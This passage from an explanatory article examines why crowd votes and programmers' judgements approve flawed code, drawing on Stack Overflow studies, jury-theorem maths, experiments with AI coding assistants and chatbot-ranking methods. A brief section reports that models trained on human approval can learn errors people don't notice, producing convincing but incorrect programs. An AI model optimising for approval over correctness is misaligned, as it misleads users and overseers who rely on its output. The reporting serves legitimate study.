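
The code selects the unit before it rounds, so it displays 999,999 bytes as 1,000 kilobytes instead of one megabyte. Between one kilobyte and one megabyte, only the 50 sizes from 999,950 to 999,999 bytes give the wrong text, or about one in 20,000. A voter who tried the code on a few files would almost certainly have seen correct results.

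Lundblad published the explanation in December 2019, about nine years after posting the answer. By then people had viewed the answer hundreds of thousands of times, and a search of GitHub turned up thousands of copies. In a 2018 study of how programmers credit borrowed code, Sebastian Baltes had ranked it as the most copied Java snippet on the site. One copy had reached OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java. OpenJDK's developers removed it because of a licence conflict after Baltes asked where it came from.

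Voting could not have led readers to a better answer, because all 22 answers on the page had the same bug or a variation of it when Lundblad wrote the article. He first fixed it by moving up a unit once the byte count reaches 999,950, and at the equivalent point for each larger unit. That exposed another bug near the top of the range. Java's ordinary decimal numbers hold only about 16 digits, too few to tell some very large byte counts apart, so 999,949,999,999,999,999 bytes came out as "1000.0 PB" instead of "999.9 PB". Lundblad fixed this too, but wrote that the final version was so hard to read that he would not copy it into production code.

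This error is mild, because "1000.0 kB" is an odd way to write a megabyte but misleads nobody about the size of a file. The upvotes were reasonable, since the code gave the right text almost every time, but they were poor evidence that anyone had tested it on edge cases.

### When the crowd repairs an answer

An early version of Lundblad's answer had a different bug that confused units based on 1,000 with units based on 1,024. It was fixed "rather quickly", probably because it affected ordinary inputs, so anybody who tried the code could notice it. Crowds are much better at removing errors that ordinary use reveals than errors that only an unusual input or an attacker would expose.

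The comments on outdated answers fit this explanation. Askers, who have the most reason to run the code, were more likely than other users to report an error message. Of the warnings, 78.6% included evidence such as a version number or a link. In 44.8% of cases, a comment supplied the up-to-date solution, more than twice the share of answers that users updated. Readers who skip the comments can therefore miss a correction.

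Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues also found that 73.5% of the warnings were the top-ranked comment under their answer. Users can vote for comments too, so readers may have voted useful warnings up to where others would see them. But a warning that is the only comment ranks first automatically, so the figure may be very weak evidence of this.

After someone notices a problem, somebody still has to change the answer. The person who noticed was a newcomer to the page in 38.2% of cases and the answer's author in 24.3%. Many authors have moved on to other work or no longer want to maintain what they wrote years ago. One author, when asked for an update, invited the commenter to make the edit, saying "I honestly would, but I don't have the time".

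Acceptance may help a little here. After a warning, users edited 30.7% of the accepted answers and 24.8% of the others, though some of those edits had nothing to do with the warning. People may take more care of accepted answers or see them more often. But the accept mark is mixed evidence of quality. *Knowledge fixation and accretion*, a 2014 analysis of the whole site, found that an answer's timing predicted acceptance as strongly as features that researchers sometimes associate with quality.

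A correction can be right when it is made and later become outdated. One answer about saving data in Microsoft's .NET system recommended a component called SoapFormatter. Three minutes later, a commenter wrote that it was obsolete and recommended BinaryFormatter instead. The advice was sound at the time, but Microsoft has since deprecated BinaryFormatter too, because an attacker can use it to run code on the victim's machine.

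### Old answers in AI training data

AI models trained on Stack Overflow can pick up its outdated advice. The risk is greater when developers train them on answers without the comments, which contain many of the corrections. Filtering answers by score would not solve this, because old answers keep their high scores. So few people now ask new questions that the site produces little fresh advice to outweigh the old.

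A Stack Overflow page shows each answer's date and any comments from later readers, while code from a model usually comes without either. If a model suggests a deprecated function, it is hard to tell where the model learned it, because the same function may appear in old projects and manuals.

Coding agents can catch some outdated answers because they run the code they write. If a function no longer exists, the program fails and the agent can look for a replacement. A deprecated function that still works produces a warning at most, so the agent has to notice the warning or check the current documentation.

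## Why do crowds approve wrong answers?

Crowds approve wrong technical answers mainly because most voters can't spot the errors, and adding more voters like them makes the crowd more likely to approve the wrong answer. Voters also influence one another through the answers' scores and order on the page, so a thousand votes may reflect far fewer independent judgements.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

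The classic argument for trusting a crowd is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that they all have the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions a larger group is more likely to be right, and a very large one is almost certain to be.

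Among 101 voters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are. If each is right with probability p, then

P(majority right) = sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. The same formula, with other group sizes, gives this table:

| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
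|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

When a flaw is slightly too hard for the typical voter to notice, a single voter gets the answer wrong a little more than half the time, but a majority vote among a thousand is practically certain to get it wrong (last column). If only one voter in five would notice the flaw, the chance that a majority of 101 voters rejects the answer is below one in a billion.

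Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals whether the market price of various artworks was above $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying yes, but the majority of the panel said yes only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, so most guessed low when they didn't recognise a piece. Counting their votes therefore counted the same background knowledge repeatedly.

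Voters who are right most of the time overall can still be wrong about a whole class of answers. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, which involve hidden flaws. Their average is 62%, and Condorcet's formula applied to that average gives a majority of 101 voters about a 99% chance of being right. In fact the majority would be right on nearly all the easier questions and wrong on nearly all the others, or right about 80% of the time overall, and adding voters would not improve on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) says that, in general, a group's accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the evidence points voters the right way, plus half the share in which it points neither way, as the group grows.

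The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains why secret ballots don't make votes independent. Voters who never communicate may still have read the same misleading tutorial, and will then tend to make the same mistake. Direct copying is worse. In one model the entry mentions, each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose there are 101 voters, including the leader, and each is right 55% of the time. If the others copy the leader one time in five, the majority is right about 59% of the time, compared with 84% if nobody copies. If they copy half the time, the majority is right 55% of the time, the same as the leader alone.

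Stack Overflow readers can leave without voting, so the few who notice a flaw in an answer could push its score down if they were much more eager to vote than everyone else. But the site's rules make downvoting harder than upvoting.

### Flaws that voters can't see

Someone who tries an answer can see whether the error message has gone. They won't see in ordinary use that the code is insecure because it trusts every certificate, or that Lundblad's byte counter gets one size in 20,000 wrong. Slow code can also go unnoticed. Code that looks for duplicates by comparing every pair of items makes 4,950 comparisons on a list of 100 and finishes at once. On a list of a million, it makes about 500 billion, which takes more than an hour at 100 million comparisons a second.

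When voters can judge only the visible property, approval measures only that property, however carefully they judge. Imagine voters who approve every answer that removes the error and reject every answer that doesn't. Their Youden's J for security is then

J = share of secure answers that remove the error − share of insecure answers that remove the error

If 80% of both secure and insecure answers remove the error, J is 0, even though voters correctly judged what they could see. Secure code often takes more steps, so it may fail more often for readers who leave one out. If only 70% of the secure answers work, J falls to −0.1, and insecure answers are approved more often. In the Java security sample, J was 0.007 for the accept mark, about what we would expect if askers judged only whether code worked, though other explanations also fit.

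Interviews with developers support this account. For *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums* (2019), Bai, Akgul and Mazurek searched GitHub for projects containing code that closely matched insecure Stack Overflow answers, then surveyed 133 of the projects' developers and interviewed 15. Of the 104 who explained how they judge code from forums, 20 said they accept it if it does what they want. "I try them out, if they work, I use them," one wrote. Others said they read the code closely or write tests for it.

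Twelve of the 15 interviewees said they had consulted forums for the project with the flaw, and eight of those had not considered security when deciding whether to use what they found. The researchers were the first to tell any of the 15 about the flaw. Nine had the same flaw, which concerns how a program turns a password into an encryption key. The program should repeat a scrambling calculation many times, because an attacker guessing passwords must then repeat it for every guess. Bai and colleagues set the minimum at 1,000 repetitions. With 20, each guess takes the attacker one-fiftieth of the computation, but the program's owner sees the same results, perhaps a fraction of a second sooner.

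The researchers found these developers through their insecure code and had no comparison group, so the numbers don't describe programmers in general. They also didn't ask how the developers vote. But 98 of the 133 had answered questions on forums, so they are probably much like the people who vote there. Sixteen of the 104 said they relied on other users' feedback to judge code, and eight of those mentioned upvotes. If the voters had checked only that the code ran, those eight were relying on votes from people who hadn't checked whether it was secure.

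### The top of the page

Voters usually see several answers at once, and they tend to pick the one at the top. Burghardt and colleagues used a dozen properties of each answer to model which ones people voted for or accepted in the 250 Stack Exchange communities. The two strongest predictors were an answer's position on the page and its share of the total words in all the answers on that page. Its author's reputation, its links and its readability mattered little. Longer answers may be better, but word count had a slightly negative effect once the model included the share. This suggests that users noticed answers that took up more of the screen than the other answers did.

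Users seemed to rely more on such shortcuts when a page had more answers. Given one answer that a user had chosen and one that the user hadn't, the model correctly identified the chosen one about nine times in ten on pages with many answers. With enough answers, a model that used only page order did almost as well. The measured effect of page order grew only because of how the researchers scaled that variable, but the scaling doesn't explain why choices became easier to predict.

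The more answers a page had, the more the accept mark also raised an answer's chance of further votes. Following the mark is a sensible shortcut for a reader with the same problem, since the code worked for somebody. But an earlier version of the paper reports a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between score and acceptance, so voters didn't just repeat the asker's choice.

Data like these can't separate the effect of position from the effect of quality, because the site sorts answers by score and the best answer may well be at the top. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2018). They took ten questions from a Stack Exchange site for people learning English, showed paid workers two or eight of the real answers to each, and asked them to choose the most correct one. One group saw the answers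 in random order without scores, while the other saw them sorted by random scores that they believed were other people's votes.

Among workers who saw the invented scores, the top half of the list got 58% of the choices when there were two answers and 68% when there were eight. Both figures would have been 50% if position had made no difference. Without scores, workers still preferred the top of a list of eight but slightly preferred the second of two answers, which the researchers couldn't explain.

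The size of a score made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for position. Scores could still do harm, because showing them strengthened the preference for the top of the page. The effects of score size and position are also hard to separate, since the higher score always appeared higher on the page in this experiment.

A change on the real site provided another test. Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest until August 2009, when it began listing them in random order. Burghardt and colleagues compared Stack Overflow votes before and after the change on pages where two answers were tied. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random. On pages with 15 answers, for example, its chance was about 45% under the old rule and about 35% under the new one. Since the random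 order put it first half the time, its chance when listed second must have been about 25%, so moving up one place almost doubled its chance.

The experiment used questions about English usage, where nobody had independently established which answer was right, and the Stack Overflow comparison did not check the code. Both tests show that position biases votes, but without verified answers they can't show how often it makes a wrong answer win.

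### How an early lead can last

Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, tested the same idea with questions that do have a correct answer, such as how many dots are in a picture. About 600 workers chose between two numbers shown in random order, and picked the first 52% of the time. Another group of about the same size also saw the numbers in random order, but with the first labeled "most popular". That group picked the first number 59% of the time.

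The researchers fitted a simple model to these choices. With probability r, a worker picks at random. Otherwise the worker takes the first option without weighing it with probability p, and in the remaining cases chooses whichever number is closer to their own guess. The label raised p from 0.05 to 0.21. Let s be the chance that somebody who does weigh the two options prefers the better one. When the worse option is listed first, the better one still gets most of the votes only if

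s > 1 / (2 × (1 − p))

For p = 0.2, s must be above 62.5%. Suppose s is 60% and nobody picks at random. While the better answer is second, it gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the votes, so it falls further behind. If it starts in first place, it gets 20% + 48% = 68% and stays ahead. The same crowd can therefore settle on either answer, depending on which one leads early. In simulations where the worse answer started 10 or 200 votes ahead, it often still led after 20,000 votes if the difference in quality was small. When the difference was large, the better answer eventually won.

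The quickest way to gain a lead on Stack Overflow is to answer first, because an answer alone on the page has no competition for votes. Half of the answers that askers eventually accepted arrived within about four and a half hours. Early answers may also deserve some of their success, since Burghardt and colleagues cite earlier research showing that on Stack Overflow they tend to come from users with higher reputations. In their own model, an answer's age had little effect once they accounted for its position and score, so early answers seem to benefit from the votes and position they gain, not from their age.

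The points system gives authors a reason to hurry. Suppose a programmer can spend an hour writing either four quick answers or one tested on unusual inputs. If each quick answer gets three upvotes, the four earn 120 points, and the careful answer needs 12 upvotes to match them. It is unlikely to get that many, because readers can't see the testing. Authors do have a reason to avoid mistakes that readers will notice, since those lead to downvotes and critical comments, but they get little reward for finding a flaw that no voter would have seen. This incentive follows from the site's rules, but measuring how much less authors test because of it would take a separate study.

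### What one false vote can do

An answer that already has upvotes may attract more because people follow the crowd or because it is good. To separate the two effects, researchers have to assign votes at random. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor did this with 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit, and published the results in 2013. MIT News reported that a comment given a false upvote was 32% more likely to get an upvote from the next person who saw it, and that its final rating was 25% higher on average.

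False downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further downvotes, but other readers upvoted comments they thought had been treated unfairly, and the two reactions cancelled out. Duncan Watts, a researcher at Microsoft who studies social influence, suggested to MIT News that users of this site may have been inclined to vote positively. If so, the result could carry over to Stack Overflow, where downvotes also seem scarce.

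A false vote might have worked by drawing in people who would have voted positively anyway. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could check this because they had seen the same users vote many times. They found little sign that false votes attracted a different kind of voter. But false votes did change how often the same groups of users voted up, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

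The evidence for technical subjects is weaker. Upvotes on comments led to more upvotes under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers found no such effect under stories about economics or IT. Perhaps people rely less on others when they can judge a claim for themselves. But comments on IT news differ from code, and readers who can't tell whether code is secure have more reason to follow others than readers who can.

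### When a minority knows the answer

A site could correct for position and herding by showing new answers in random order and hiding their scores until enough people had voted. Burghardt and colleagues also propose an algorithm that estimates which answer would win if nobody favoured the one listed first, using the votes and the order of the answers when each vote was cast. In their simulations, it did at least as well as sorting by popularity, and often better after 20 to 50 votes. But it finds the answer most voters would choose on reflection, which is still wrong if most of them can't see the flaw.

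Prelec and colleagues devised a method for this harder case. They ask people what they think the answer is and what share of other people will give each answer. They select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. One test question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everybody to agree with them. Those who know about Harrisburg also know that most people don't, so they too expect many to say yes.

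An invented example applies this to code. Ask 100 programmers whether an insecure snippet is secure:

| | Number of programmers | Share of "secure" votes they predict |
|---|---|---|
| Say "secure" | 70 | 90% |
| Say "insecure" | 30 | 80% |
| Average prediction | | 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% |

People predicted that 87% would say "secure", but only 70% did. The other 30% said "insecure", more than the 13% predicted, so the method selects "insecure" even though it lost the vote.

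Suppose 60% of people would call Philadelphia the capital if it weren't, and 90% would if it were. "Yes" wins either way, so the majority vote doesn't reveal which is true. People unsure which is true will predict that between 60% and 90% of others will say yes. If the actual figure is 60%, it falls below their predictions, which shows that the true answer is no. Prelec and colleagues prove that, with enough respondents who reason this way, the method always picks the answer best supported by the available evidence. They also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can do so. People who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right, so giving confident voters more weight would not have helped.

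Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 yes-or-no items, including state capitals, general knowledge, art prices, and dermatologists' judgements of whether a skin lesion was malignant. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where respondents mostly predicted that answers would split fairly evenly, so the method had few chances to overturn the majority.

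The method can't find knowledge that nobody has. All 22 answers on Lundblad's page had some version of the rounding bug, and if no respondent knew about it, their predictions could not have revealed it. The method also depends on how well people know what others believe. Suppose a snippet is secure, but 10 programmers in 100 think it is insecure because of an old rumour, and know that they are a minority. If they predict 90% "secure" votes, and the other 90, who haven't heard the rumour, predict 97%, the average prediction is 96.3%. The actual share is 90%, so the method wrongly selects "insecure". The proof excludes this case by assuming that people know how often each answer would come up if the snippet were secure and if it were insecure.

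A site also couldn't apply the method to its existing votes, because nobody asked those voters what they expected others to think. It would have to ask for predictions along with new votes, and some users might lie. For example, someone who wanted "secure" to win could predict very few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring rule that rewards accurate predictions.

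## How well do programmers judge answers whose correctness is known?

Programmers who are looking for errors do better than votes on Stack Overflow, but they still approve a large share of wrong answers. In three studies that measured this share, it was about 39%, 51% and 61%. Two of those studies also measured the programmers' confidence, which was almost as high when they missed an error as when they caught one.

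### Choosing between two programs

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built CodePrefBench to compare human judgement with an answer key. It contains pairs of Python programs in which one is known to be better. Each correctness pair has a working program and an AI-written one that failed tests. In the efficiency pairs, both programs work, and the better one needs fewer processor instructions. Each security pair has a program that a static analyser flagged and a version that an AI model repaired so that the analyser no longer flagged it.

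The judges were 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years' experience. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. A tie earned half a point, the average score for a random guess.

| Property | Pairs | Chose the better program | Tie | Chose the worse program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
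| Security | 207 | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

The developers scored 59.7% on security, only a little better than guessing, mostly because they called 153 of the 207 pairs equally secure. Those answers earned half a point each, or 76.5 of the 123.5 points in their total. The other 47 points must have come from correct choices, which leaves only seven pairs where they picked the vulnerable program. When the developers did see a difference in security, they were right 87% of the time, compared with 78% for efficiency.

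A rater who has to pick a winner but can't tell which program is more secure will choose on other grounds, such as which is easier to read. If those grounds are unrelated to security, the errors roughly cancel out over many pairs. But secure code often needs extra steps, as the certificate example showed, so a rater who likes short code would tend to prefer the insecure version.

All three developers sometimes made the same mistake. In one pair, one program passed a process number to the operating system's shell, while the other ran the same command without the shell. All three preferred the version with the shell. A shell also runs any commands hidden in the text it receives, so an attacker who can replace the number with other text can make the program delete files. In a correctness pair, all three overlooked that the task was to count only lower-case letters.

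Haste probably doesn't explain the security result, since developers spent about nine minutes on each security or efficiency pair, compared with 6.8 on each correctness pair. The average across all pairs was 7.8 minutes per developer, which comes to about $6 per pair for three developers at California's minimum wage. Their notes suggest that correctness was easier to judge partly because they could test it by hand, while judging security took specialist knowledge.

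The best of the 2024 AI models scored 99.5% on security but only 68.9% on correctness. In many of the security pairs, the correct choice depended on a well-known risky function, which a model may recognise from its training data. The analyser that supplied the answer key can flag code that is harmless in context, so a few of the developers' ties may have been reasonable.

Doubling a score and subtracting one puts it on the same scale as Youden's J. That gives 0.70 for correctness, 0.50 for efficiency and 0.19 for security, all well above the value for the accept mark in the Java security sample. The comparison is rough because these developers saw two solutions to the same task side by side, which makes a difference easier to spot.

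### Wrong answers that read well

Judging one item at a time is harder. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result and raise an error if it isn't. AI models had written one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions. Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones, so

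J = 0.739 + 0.490 − 1 = 0.23

The false approval rate was 51%. Half of the assertions were correct, so at these error rates an approved assertion had only about a 59% chance of being correct.

The largest gap came from a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion did not remove repeats from the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion expects two and raises an error. Only 10% of participants rejected it, while 92% accepted the correct assertion for the same function. Another function had the opposite pattern, with 82% rejecting the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepting the correct one. The average J therefore doesn't show the big differences between items.

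Ten more programmers explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. They often compared each part of the assertion with the function's description. This works when the assertion leaves something out, but the faulty assertion about shared items appears to cover everything in the description. An example with a repeated item would have exposed the fault. Participants used such counterexamples mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had, and they had little reason to suspect this assertion.

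Prose can make a wrong answer even more convincing. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5, and found errors in 52% of the answers. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.5, so that error rate is out of date, but how readers reacted to the errors is still of interest.

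Twelve programmers, mostly students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers formatted the same way, for up to eight questions. They had 20 minutes and could search the web and run the code, but they couldn't consult Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation.

ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so the baseline for the 77% is about 62%. If participants saw all eight equally often, they preferred ChatGPT's answer in about 43% of the comparisons where it was wrong and 21% of those where it was right. It would be strange for participants to favor wrong answers, but this result rests on only about 20 choices. If three of them had been for correct ChatGPT answers instead of wrong ones, the 77% would have fallen to about the baseline. The safer conclusion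 is that ChatGPT's answers had no visible advantage when they were right.

When asked directly about correctness, participants failed to recognize 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. They often missed errors that they could have found only by running the code or reading long documentation. All of them tested part of at least one answer, but they couldn't test everything in 20 minutes. Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. One said of its style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Even so, ten named correctness as a main reason for their preferences.

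### Running tests that miss the defect

Even with more time and a working program to test, people can still misjudge code if they test the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that edits the program itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect that the required checks didn't catch in two others. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment identified the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

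The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%) and handed in faulty code in the other 43. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 |
| Participant did more than the required check | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
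| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The biggest drop was from the number of tasks with some extra checking to the number with a relevant check. In 23 tasks, participants only reran an existing example, asked the agent to "check" its work, or did something similarly general. In five others, they produced output that showed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

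One task was to total a gym member's charges. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed it. Another task was to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The faulty code also merged classes when one started exactly as the other ended, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Only one of 12 participants fixed this fault. The overall detection rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant.

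Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They were not typing for 62% of the time they spent on defects they resolved, compared with 43% for those they missed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference is suggestive at best.

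Participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three. Between the two rounds, they learned how their earlier solutions had performed. They didn't do extra checks more often afterwards, but their checks exposed the defect more often and they were better at recognising it. Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

These were small tasks with planted defects, and one participant admitted to checking less because little was at stake. People might be more careful with their own software, but it is usually much larger, and nobody tells them afterwards which defects they missed.

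### Confidence after a missed error

Participants in the agent study rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the finished code met the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a silent defect (79%), they gave a 4 or a 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. In the second round, after they had seen their earlier results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. They were nearly as confident about the timetable task, which only one in 12 got right, as about the refund task (4.08 against 4.50).

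Kaufman and Murali found the same pattern with assertions. Participants' average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. The developers who judged pairs for Liu and colleagues never reported low confidence. They were "very" confident more often about security (19.2%) than about efficiency (11.3%), even though they saw no difference in most of the security pairs.

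A likely reason is that a flaw someone hasn't noticed can't lower their confidence. A participant who reruns the supplied example gets the expected output whether the code is correct or has a flaw that the example doesn't trigger. Each successful run is reassuring, so confidence rises with the number of checks passed, even when none of them could have exposed a flaw.

Explanations can have a similar effect. Some assertions came with a comment that left out part of what the assertion required. Participants judged these less accurately than assertions with an exact comment, yet were more confident than when they had no comment (4.25 against 3.99).

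People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants in the agent study caught one silent defect and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checking across tasks, because people who generally gave high ratings didn't generally check more. Finding a defect may also have led people to rate their checking higher.

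AI help may also make people more confident in code they write themselves. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their solutions as more secure. However, another experiment found only marginal differences in security, and in a third the assistant improved security on the harder of two problems.

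### Preferred tools and faster work

Programmers' actions might be a better guide to the value of an AI's suggestions than their confidence. Companies can easily record how often users accept a suggestion or copy code from a chat. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether these rates predict how much a model helps. In *The RealHumanEval*, they gave 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve coding tasks, either without AI or with one of seven models.

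The researchers combined autocomplete and chat versions of each model to measure time and helpfulness. Those without AI took about 400 seconds per task:

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness (1 to 10) | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 | 78 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 3.3 | 64 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 4.2 | 10 seconds more |

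Programmers liked CodeLlama-34b least by all three measures, but they worked faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. They complained that its suggestions didn't reflect the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five. The delay annoyed them but didn't significantly affect their performance.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't correlate with performance. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from three models, since GPT-3.5 came first on both measures. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could also be due to chance (p = 0.19). The firmest result is that people using the chat version of the larger CodeLlama completed tasks about 23% faster than those using the smaller one (margin of error 3% to 39%). They showed no sign of preferring it. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

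The researchers also recorded whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later. By this measure CodeLlama-34b did better than CodeLlama-7b, consistent with the time results. Keeping a suggestion is stronger evidence that it was useful than accepting it, because a programmer may accept a suggestion only to look at it more closely. However, programmers would also keep an insecure suggestion that works.

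### What expertise buys

In the agent study, more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Participants who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the trend barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share of defects fixed. Dissanayake and colleagues note that less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

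But in the assertion study, none of programming experience, knowledge of Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. Kabir and colleagues also found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting wrong answers about it, although 12 people are too few to rule one out.

The kind of task may explain the difference. In the agent study, it helped to think of an input that would break the code, run it and understand the result, which experienced programmers do regularly. The assertion study mostly tested close reading of a dense line of logic, and years of programming may provide little practice at that. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and with samples of this size, chance could account for some of the disagreement.

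A survey of people who program for research, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), found that those with less than about four years' experience were more confident in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience were more confident in themselves. Their methods of checking hardly varied with experience, and over half ran the code. The more experienced programmers may still have chosen better test inputs, which a survey answer wouldn't show. If they didn't, they were more confident in themselves but not much better at catching errors.

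General skill also doesn't guarantee that a programmer can recognize a particular kind of flaw. The developers in CodePrefBench judged correctness well but mostly missed security flaws. Specialists should notice more, but even the trained reviewers of C++ answers at first agreed only slightly more than chance.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used 10,461 comparisons of AI answers that two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each judged. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons. On 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Both groups still ranked the six AI models in the same order overall, because the differences largely averaged out.

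The 9.2% is weaker evidence of a difference between experts and crowdworkers than it seems. If every judge, expert or not, had the same 82% chance of choosing the first answer, two pairs whose members agreed with each other would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. Comparing two pairs of crowdworkers would show how much of the figure is ordinary disagreement, but Jha's analysis doesn't do this. It also has no answer key, so it can't show whether the experts were right more often where the groups differed.

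Programmers sometimes disagree about code when neither side is wrong. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experts to compare programs that were meant to work equally well but differed in features such as the number of comments. In one example, an expert strongly preferred a Fibonacci program with extensive comments, while two others preferred a version with few. Both versions crash when given zero, but the experts were not asked about that.

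## What happens when approval ranks or trains AI models?

Ranking AI models by approval favours those that write long, well-formatted answers, and a statistical adjustment for style corrects only part of this bias. Training a model on approval can do more damage, because the model may learn to make errors that people don't notice. In one experiment, students approved far more of a model's programs after this training, although hardly any more were correct.

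### Blind voting

Chatbot Arena, renamed Arena in January 2026, is a website where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. The formula accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, so a model can't raise its rating just by facing weak ones.

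An answer's position seems to sway these voters less than it sways voters on Stack Overflow. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. Answers labelled A won 35.8% of the votes, answers labelled B won 36.7%, and the rest were ties.

Many votes still carry little information. Over 1,000 prompts were just greetings such as "hi there". Users picked a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with 72.5% across the whole data set, even though the two replies often barely differed. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming, and model rankings varied by topic, so the overall ranking depends partly on what visitors asked.

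### Style control

LMSYS, the research group that created the site, asked in *Does style matter?* (2024) why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many people's experience suggested otherwise. The group applied style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the effect of answer length and formatting from the ratings, and the ranking changed.

Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

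P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + w × d)))

Here a and b are the models' scores, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and w is the weight that voters give to that difference. Without the last term, this is the original formula written another way. For length, d starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

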